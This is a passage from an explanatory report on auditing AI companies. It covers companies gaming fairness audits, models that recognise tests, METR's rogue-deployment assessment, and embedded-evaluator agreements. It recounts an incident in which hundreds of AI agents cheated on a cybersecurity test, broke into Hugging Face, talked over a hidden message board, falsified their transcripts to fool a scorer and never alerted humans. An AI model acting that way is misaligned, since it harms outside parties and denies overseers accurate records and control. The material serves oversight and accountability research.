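The most serious possibility is that the company recognises the auditor's queries and answers them differently from other queries. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) analyses a worst case in which the company receives all the audit queries at once, knows they are audit queries, and alters as few answers as possible to appear fair.

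Suppose a tool would approve 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women. The company falsely tells the auditor that the tool approved another 100 women, so both groups appear to have a 60% approval rate. The company has changed only 10% of the answers it reports, and it still treats real applicants as before. The auditor can't detect this from the approval rates alone.

The auditor needs some idea of what honest answers would look like, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call a prior. It could be a public dataset with correct answers, or a similar model. But they prove that a company that knows the prior can always defeat it by giving her answers that satisfy both the fairness test and her expectations, as long as such a set of answers exists.

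They therefore propose that the auditor collect her own test cases with known correct answers and keep the answers secret. Suppose experts have judged which of the 1,000 applicants are qualified, and unaltered tools' answers differ from the experts' judgments for about 3% of applicants, or about 30 people. The altered answers include 100 changes, and at most 30 of these could have corrected a mistake. The other 70 or more must be new mistakes, so the error rate would be at least 7%. An auditor who allows up to 5% would notice the discrepancy.

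On a harder task, where unaltered tools disagree with the experts 20% of the time, she might not notice the changes. If half of the company's changes corrected mistakes and half created new ones, the disagreement rate would still be 20%.

The auditor's chance of detecting the change also depends on the gap between groups' approval rates in her own experts' answers. If her experts approved men and women at the same rate, altering the tool's answers to look fair would move them closer to her experts' answers, and in the theory her chance of catching the company would fall to zero. Her chance rises as the gap in her experts' answers approaches the most disagreement she will tolerate.

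When the answers the auditor receives do contain a gap, a company that had really equalised its approval rates for everyone could have given the same answers as one that was cheating, and she would flag both. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues rule this out by assuming that an honest company's model always falls within her tolerance, which a real auditor can't take for granted.

The researchers tested the idea on photographs of celebrities and on US census data from Minnesota. Depending on the task, a company could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the task was to tell whether a person was smiling, which is easy for models, the gap the company could hide shrank towards zero as the auditor used more cases, up to 5,000. In the other examples they show, including predicting who had a job, some unfairness stayed hidden however many cases the auditor used.

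Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite the Social Science One error and the 2020 election study as evidence that companies behave differently under audit. Neither is a clear example, since the first made Facebook look worse and the second had an obvious explanation. The theory shows what a dishonest company could do but doesn't establish how often companies do it.

An auditor would do better with genuine answers that the company gave to ordinary users. Suppose she has 50 of them and submits the same inputs in a formal audit. A company that alters 10% of its answers at random has a 0.5% chance of leaving all 50 unchanged (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). But the company might search its logs for inputs it has already answered and repeat those answers. She could therefore also send new inputs of the same kind from ordinary accounts and compare the overall rates with those in the audit. This takes a larger sample,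 but the company would have to recognise her accounts to interfere.

### Cross-checks and what they miss

An auditor can run most of these checks without special access, although some need information from the company.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the records with a published total or an independent panel | A missing group, as in the Social Science One data | Omissions too small to change the total, or a flaw that both sources share |
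| Look for known cases in the records | Deleted or lost records | Omissions among people unlike the known cases, and false contents |
| Ask for every analysis the company ran | Unpublished results | Analyses the company conceals, and questions it never studied |
| Ask for a dated list of changes to the system | A temporary setting, as in the 2020 election study | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Send the same queries through the app and the API | Filters, routing or prompts that affect only one of them | The effects of long-term memory, and a company that recognises the test accounts |
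| Run a model equality test | Substituted or altered models | Small changes in precision, differences on other prompts, and a reference that is itself wrong |
| Keep a private set of cases with known answers | Answers altered to look fair | Alterations on hard tasks, or where the auditor's own answers show no gap |
| Repeat the tests later without notice | A system that changed after the audit | Changes that the company reversed between tests |

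A company that wants to deceive an auditor has to get past every check she uses, and it is harder to prepare for checks she hasn't announced. For example, she can tell the company that she will compare its records with outside sources, but not say which ones. The design of the audit also affects which checks she can use. In P2NIA, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proposed to deal with population bias, the company runs its model on its own data and gives the auditor an anonymised or synthetic version of the results. Because she never queries the model, she can't use most of the checks on the system, and she would need other evidence, such as cryptographic proof of which model ran, to know that the results are real.

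## Examining unreleased models and incidents inside a company

Most of these checks require the auditor to query the model, so auditors can't run them on a model that the company keeps to itself. Companies often use a new model for their own work, a practice called internal deployment, long before they release it to the public, and they never release some models. Outside auditors have usually seen an unreleased model only by invitation, shortly before its launch.

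### What a test before release can miss

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model just before release is not enough.

Serious harm could happen during internal deployment. A model that helps the company's researchers might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. An outsider who tested the final version months later could not prevent this.

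Safety also depends on the company's procedures. An auditor can't find out by querying a model whether the company monitors every place where staff use it, or how staff respond when a monitor raises an alarm.

Apollo's remaining reason is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adjust its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a review by the think tank IAPS, reports that OpenAI, Apollo and Anthropic have shown that the most advanced models can make this distinction very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

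Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 50 real tasks, but recognises 90% of an auditor's test tasks and always behaves well on those. If the auditor runs 300 test tasks, she has about a 55% chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.998^300 ≈ 0.55). She would then report that the model misbehaves at most 1% of the time, which is half the true rate. If the model couldn't recognise tests, her chance of seeing no misbehaviour would be about 0.2%. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including white-box access.

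Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before continuing to build more advanced models. The claims concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. An auditor would need different evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Evidence an outside auditor would need |
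|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, scoring rules and transcripts |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The finished model |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Logs of the company's own use |
| Someone would detect subversive reasoning | Chains of thought, and details of how the company monitors them |

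A test of the finished model addresses only the second claim directly. To address the first, Apollo's *we need 3rd party training run assessments* proposes that an outside organisation review the sensitive details of a training run and publish only its conclusion. Developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider could learn, but Apollo argues that the reviewer could build up expertise in scheming by examining several companies. That would work only if such reviews became normal practice.

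Apollo says that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. This seems right for the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI did not intend to release it and so would not have given it a pre-release test. The claim is less certain for the rest, which were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI offers to the public. Testing many copies at once might have revealed the same behaviour, although testing one copy at a time would not have. Apollo also has a stake in the argument, because it wants to examine unreleased models inside companies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) later announced an agreement to place six people inside OpenAI for four months.

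Testing models before release is still worth doing, because it is the last chance to find a problem before millions of people can use the model. For some dangers, such as a chatbot that helps people make weapons, most of the risk comes from public access. IAPS calls such tests the core empirical method for judging whether an advanced system is safe.

A pre-release test can also cover internal deployment, at least in simulation. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave an early copy the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and tested whether it would sabotage safety research. AISI has also described a schedule for testing a model throughout its life, including when it overtakes the best existing models during training, when the company adds major features after release, and when outside developments give users new ways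 to draw out its abilities.

### Four companies in one assessment

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, tried assessing companies instead of a particular model. It designed the process behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. They also shared a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which non-public information could be published, and then wrote the public report.

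METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed the agents' means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. METR expected this to change considerably within months.

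METR could verify some of this itself. It ran its own tests on the models the companies shared and could read the reasoning behind each answer. It compared these results with tests of public models and with published research.

METR had to rely on the companies for much of the rest of its information. No test of one model can show that the company doesn't have a stronger one. METR also depended on what the companies told it about their use and monitoring of AI, although at Anthropic it could also draw on a separate exercise in which an embedded red team looked for weaknesses. Opportunity depends on how well a company's monitoring works, so the finding about opportunity is probably less firm than the finding about means.

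METR states at the start of the report that no company removed anything important to its conclusions, except where the text says otherwise. This is useful, but it is METR's own judgement, and readers can't tell from it how much the companies took out. METR acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. But any company could have left the project unannounced until it approved the use of its information. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have read a report on the other four without learning about those two. METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

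### Six days at OpenAI

METR took part in a narrower and deeper examination that summer. In July OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

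On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried it out at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and working conditions in unusual detail. They had planned to stay for two days but spent six there over three visits, because OpenAI invited them back twice to deal with gaps in the data.

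OpenAI set the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material that the investigators read came from 7 July or later. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only for testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- What reasoning did they give, and how did it change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
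- Did they work together?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The answer is probably yes. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the way the instructions require, so an agent given one of those programs had a reason to look for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the breach went, or how well OpenAI investigated it. It also excluded events after 13 July, when OpenAI says agents compromised more of its own infrastructure. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did in one week of July, but could not explain why OpenAI had failed to stop them.

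### How much of the evidence arrived, and when

The agents were supposed to work separately, but many of them had found a way to exchange messages. The investigators' main records were these messages and the transcripts showing each agent's actions and chain of thought. They received these records in stages.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Estimated share of relevant activity in the transcripts |
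|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | A little over 90% |

(Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. They amounted to a little over 70,000 separate messages and files.)

The percentages come from a version of the known-cases check that any auditor can use on company records. Every message had a sender, so the investigators took random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. After the second visit, they had 15 sampled messages about the attack on Hugging Face and could find the sender's transcript for only three. This sample is too small for a good estimate, since the true share of messages with a matching transcript could plausibly be anywhere from about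 4% to 48%, but it suggested that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and found the senders of 25%. It estimated the true share at roughly 30%, allowing for some that the search had missed.

On 3 August, METR asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it as long as the report stated the limitation. OpenAI chose that option because collecting everything would take much longer. After the coverage estimate, OpenAI became willing to supply more and invited the investigators back to look at a more complete set.

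The new set was also easier to judge, because an outsider could understand how OpenAI had chosen it and consider what that method would miss. OpenAI had assembled the earlier set by searching for signs of the break-in, which would tend to pick out the most obvious cases. For the third visit, it simply searched for ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the location of the main message board.

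The investigators repeated their check with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had sent 93 of them and the likely sender of six more, leaving one unexplained. METR concludes that the agents in its dataset wrote "well over 95%" of the messages. That is probably right, but this check alone doesn't quite rule out 95%, because with one miss in 100, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from just under 95% to almost 100%. The dataset covers a smaller share of the agents' activity than of the agents themselves because many transcripts have gaps or end early.

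The check also can't detect an agent that never used the message board. The investigators found that agents sometimes communicated elsewhere, but believe this was a small minority of their communication. When OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had already gained administrator rights over part of the system that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the messages, but can't rule it out.

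The transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, then tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Stretches with many known times were overrepresented in the test, so errors are probably larger elsewhere, but the order of events is probably reliable for most of the account.

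### Transcripts that agents had falsified

In this case the agents had altered the records, which auditors normally worry that the company has done. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries. These entries showed either a different action from the one the agent had taken or a result that the action had not produced.

Every falsification the investigators found was small and easy to spot, and seemed to be an experiment. The agents' reasoning suggested that they meant to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. The investigators found no case of an agent falsifying a transcript to deceive people. But the search that produced the figure of 96 missed several cases the investigators found in other ways, so the true number is probably higher. More skilful falsifications would also have been harder to detect.

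The investigators learned about this only on the third visit. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries. If they had left after the two planned days, they might have published conclusions based on these records without knowing that some were false.

In this case, chains of thought appear to have been more trustworthy than records of actions. Agents showed little tendency to falsify their reasoning, and a search for attempts to do so found none. This may not last, because a model that expected people to read its reasoning would have more reason to disguise it.

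### Using OpenAI's model to investigate OpenAI's models

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. A person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens (roughly 750,000 words), so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked selected passages themselves.

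METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of this model, which it values at about $400,000. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third, and switched off safety filters that had interfered with the work. An organisation without this help could not have done the same analysis in the same time.

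Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the investigators themselves warned that relying on AI analysts could weaken their findings. The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

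The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine the evidence, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign of deception in its output, but they are not confident that they would have noticed it.

Future investigators could reduce some of these risks. For example, a person could check a random sample of the AI's classifications against the original transcripts. If 60 in a row were right, readers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 5%. Another company's model could also repeat the main searches, although OpenAI would have to let a competitor's model read its raw chains of thought.

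### What only inside records could show

According to The Decoder, Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in a forensic analysis of its own systems. But a victim's records can't show how many agents were behind those actions or why they acted.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

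The investigators also revised the explanation of the motive, though their evidence supports a change of emphasis more than a complete correction. Early accounts described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators had their AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts recorded an interest in the scorer for 97 of them, and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts for 89. They classified learning about or reaching the scorer as the main motive for around 60%, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for roughly 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they found the two motives often hard to tell apart.

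Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no agent did. Nobody could have inferred this from the traffic that reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that it had essentially no direct quotations from the models' reasoning, while METR's had many. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he wrote that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what was already public and left most of the important questions unanswered. The two reports had different purposes, as OpenAI's was partly about why its safeguards had failed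 and how it would fix them. Even so, the public would have known much less about how the agents reasoned without the outside investigators.

### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI chose the dates, collected the data and supplied the model that analysed it. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct quotations from chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Its comments went beyond confidential material and led to changes in the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

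The best reasons to doubt METR's independence come from its own disclosures. It says its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that during the investigation it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions about drafting and redactions. METR also says on its website that the companies it has worked with on risk assessments give it free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR made similar admissions in the Frontier Risk Report, and one reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

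METR replies that it stands by its conclusions despite these pressures, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with data and staff time. METR also published the terms so readers can judge them. As in the Frontier Risk Report, a statement at the top says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

The investigators reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacked another company, and that OpenAI's first selections of data covered less than a third of the relevant activity. These findings don't read like an attempt to protect a client. The objection is stronger against the choice of questions. Jackson and Ford (2026) wrote in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice the agents' activity, going back to late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. The investigators had agreed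 not to examine why nobody acted on that, which is one of the most important questions about the incident.

A company might reasonably limit a first investigation so that the work finishes quickly. The company could still let the outsiders choose what to leave out, or commit to a second investigation of the remaining questions.

### What a root-cause investigation would need

Shortly before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents like this one. As The Decoder describes it, AI companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents seriously misbehave, and independent researchers would lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst cases. The Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

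METR wants an investigation to establish what happened, what caused it (including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour), and whether the company's planned remedy would work. It accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that a narrower investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI was of this narrower kind and met only some of the needs METR listed.

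| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | Transcripts covering a little over 90% of message-board activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
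| The ability to search training data for similar incidents | None, since the causes in training were out of scope |
| Ideally, ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes | None |

The main model was missing because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. Locking the model away was a sensible precaution after it had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from testing any explanation for the attack.

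Suppose the investigators suspected that impossible tasks caused the cheating. With access to the model in a sealed environment, they could give 100 copies a solvable task and another 100 an impossible one, then compare how many tried to cheat. Without that access, they could only look for patterns in the transcripts. OpenAI had selected the final set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents it launched had done so, so the investigators had almost no transcripts from agents that hadn't used the board. They could see that the agents that cheated had often been given impossible tasks, but not how many agents with impossible tasks never cheated.

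OpenAI could have narrowed this gap without reactivating the model by adding a random sample of transcripts from agents that never found the board. A few hundred would have been enough for a rough comparison. But investigators would need the model's training records, and probably the model itself, to learn how it came to behave this way. A company that expects to need such answers would have to preserve both securely from the day it discovers an incident.

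## Setting and judging the terms of access

The investigators at OpenAI could not explain why nobody there had acted on the early signs of trouble, because their agreement with the company did not cover that question. A reader who didn't know this might assume they had looked into it and found nothing wrong. An auditor's agreement with a company is therefore part of the evidence and deserves the same scrutiny as the sample size or choice of queries.

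### The September pledges

According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the leaders of several companies that build the most advanced AI called in September 2026 for "pacing" its development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and that Sam Altman responded on 12 September with the same pledge for OpenAI. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding outsiders.

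Altman's phrase was "employee-like access", as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The phrase is vague because employees of the same company have very different access. A senior safety researcher at OpenAI, for example, can probably open training data that a recruiter can't.

Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that was more specific. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) has five conditions:

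- Evaluators are independent. They control what they write, disclose conflicts of interest, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company may remove material only within a time limit, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
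- The company does not retaliate over an unflattering finding, and evaluators can count on keeping their funding after one.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The last condition lets an outsider check whether access is "employee-like". The letter compares the evaluator with the senior staff who do similar risk assessments for the company. An evaluator can ask what those staff can open, search and run, whom they can talk to, and which of these things she can't do.

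The letter's signatories signed in a personal capacity. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Stephen Casper and Miles Brundage, whose papers on audit access appeared earlier. Others work for organisations that want to do the embedding, such as METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave. These signatories have an interest in generous terms, as the companies do in narrow ones.

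The letter also points to AEF-1, the same forum's standard for minimum operating conditions in outside evaluations. METR's Frontier Risk Report was among the first to use it. When an auditor reports her conditions under a common standard, readers don't have to work out what an unfamiliar contract leaves out.

None of the five conditions requires the company to act on what evaluators find. Apollo Research warned at the end of September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about developing new models, or if evaluators lack access or resources. A contract can't force a company to take advice, but it can require the company to reply publicly to each finding by a fixed date.

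### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI introduced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms that OpenAI and the assessors have described.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, and some researchers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
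| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Saved copies of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

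(Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Reward hacking is earning the reward without doing the task as intended.)

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers make their models safer. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful to OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count it as a fourth independent opinion.

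OpenAI has given reasons for both the programme and its limits. According to NPR, Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly important. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for judging key safety claims. The company matches access to the needs of each assessment. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

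The industry hasn't agreed on standards, but AEF-1 already existed, and the forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier. OpenAI could have adopted those conditions or explained which ones it considered unworkable.

### Who sets the questions

A company that chooses an auditor's questions can keep problems out of the report without editing it. Under METR's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI picked the training run, while METR sets its own priorities within that run and decides which searches and experiments to try. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, and that description leaves less room to pick a convenient run than "a recent run" would. But even a thorough examination of it would reveal little about smaller runs that used different tasks or rewards.

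Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, which cover training, testing, internal use and detection. Because the list is fixed, readers can see which claims the assessor couldn't test. Apollo's reports will also include the questions it couldn't assess.

An agreement can protect the auditor's choice of questions with a sentence such as "The auditor chooses the questions within the agreed subject and may publish a list of those the company declined." The company may still have good reason to decline some. Without the list, readers can't tell a question the company ruled out from one that nobody thought to ask.

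### What the auditor may see

The words "selected" and "relevant" in an access clause matter because someone has to decide which material qualifies. Suppose a company has 40 internal safety tests, four of them badly flawed, and shows an assessor ten. If it picks the ten at random, she has about a 30% chance of seeing none of the flawed ones. If it picks the tests it considers best, she will probably see none of them. In either case, her report could be accurate about all ten tests.

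Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can ask for more access during the six weeks and that OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This commitment is probably the most useful term in the agreement, because OpenAI can't refuse a request without readers finding out.

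Access to people is harder to arrange than access to files. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said talking to employees helps assessors find their blind spots. Messages could also help, since an engineer's early doubt about a safeguard is more likely to appear in a chat than in a finished safety document.

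Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's staff, the staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But the rule would discourage the employees assessors most need to hear from, those who have noticed a problem and don't want their managers to know they reported it.

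Information from employees then has to pass another test before Apollo can publish it. Imagine that an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. Apollo has three options:

1. It can look for the gap in the monitoring records, if it has access to them, and publish what it finds.
2. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming what the engineer said, and publish that.
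3. If OpenAI declines, it can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee can be wrong and a casual remark is poor evidence for a published finding. But it also gives the company a say over which of its employees' statements count. In the third case, readers would learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, but not that a monitor had been off. A better rule would let Apollo publish a statement, labelled as unconfirmed, once two employees had made it separately.

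### Who approves the staff, and who pays

OpenAI must review and approve the people Transluce sends, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some check of this kind before it shows outsiders an unreleased model. However, "conflict of interest" is broad enough to exclude a former employee who left on bad terms or a researcher who has criticised the company in public, even though such people may know where to look for problems.

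When a company can reject people the assessor proposes, the agreement can limit the harm by listing the permitted grounds for rejection, requiring written reasons, and letting the assessor publish the number of rejections. The approval clause would have done little damage if OpenAI rejected none of eight people Transluce proposed, but readers would want to know why if it rejected five.

Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide devices and a temporary workspace. Taking no payment removes the most obvious pressure on an auditor, but the auditor still has to pay its staff, so only organisations with donors or other income can work on these terms. Free computing can also be worth a great deal, as it was when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack.

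The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow a company to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluator has no other significant business with the company. The company could pay the whole fee into an account held by a third party before the work begins, so that it can't withhold the money after reading the draft.

Other financial ties can matter more than a fee. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence, but readers of Goodfire's findings should still know that the company it examined had considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which usually means a wait before an auditor can go to work for the company she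 examined.

### Who may redact the report

A redaction right does the most damage when readers can't tell that the company has used it. Suppose auditors examine 100 companies, 50 of which have the same serious problem. They find it in 40 of those 50 and raise no false alarms. If the auditors can publish freely, 60 reports show no problem, but 10 of those 60 companies (17%) have it.

If the companies remove half of the 40 findings without leaving a trace, 80 reports look clean, and 30 of those 80 companies (38%) have the problem. A clean report is then much less reassuring, even though the auditors were just as good at their work.

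If each auditor can say that a redaction affected her conclusion, readers can tell which 20 reports were altered. They still don't know what those auditors found, but they can trust the other 60 reports as much as before. Apollo calls this right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot.

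Both Apollo and Transluce have some protection of this kind. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

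OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact material for broader reasons than the forum's conditions allow. It can request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. The forum's conditions limit redaction to a closed list of critical interests. Under those conditions, a company could remove the details of how a filter works, since attackers could use them, but it would struggle to justify removing the fact that the filter failed 30% of the time.

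Transluce's agreement refers to OpenAI's right to "request" redactions, and Transluce has editorial control over its report. This leaves some doubt about who decides if they disagree. An agreement should specify who decides, and ideally it should let the auditor replace a removed passage with a general description of it, as METR did when it paraphrased quotations that OpenAI wouldn't allow.

### What may be published, and when

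Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. If OpenAI's tests work well on released models and badly on the internal model, Transluce's public report will include only the good results.

Investigators working under Transluce's terms could have published very little about most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, because those agents ran on an internal model.

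The complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Its members can therefore read about problems that the public can't, and they are better placed to act on them. Outsiders, though, will have no way to tell whether the committee acted on a worrying report. The committee could publish the date it received the report, the number of recommendations and how many OpenAI had carried out six months later, without describing an unreleased model.

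A narrower restriction would protect most of the same secrets. The agreement could let Transluce publish whether the results for internal models were better or worse than for released ones. Alternatively, it could lift the ban when OpenAI releases the model or after a fixed period.

Delay can weaken a report as much as redaction. When METR assessed four companies in early 2026, it expected its main conclusion to change considerably within months. If a company had held back such a report for half a year, it would have been out of date when published. The forum therefore asks for a time limit on redaction. In a contract this could read "The company has 14 days to request redactions, after which the auditor may publish." Details of security flaws that the company hasn't yet fixed may need to be withheld for longer, but the auditor can publish the rest of the report in the meantime.

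### How disputes are settled

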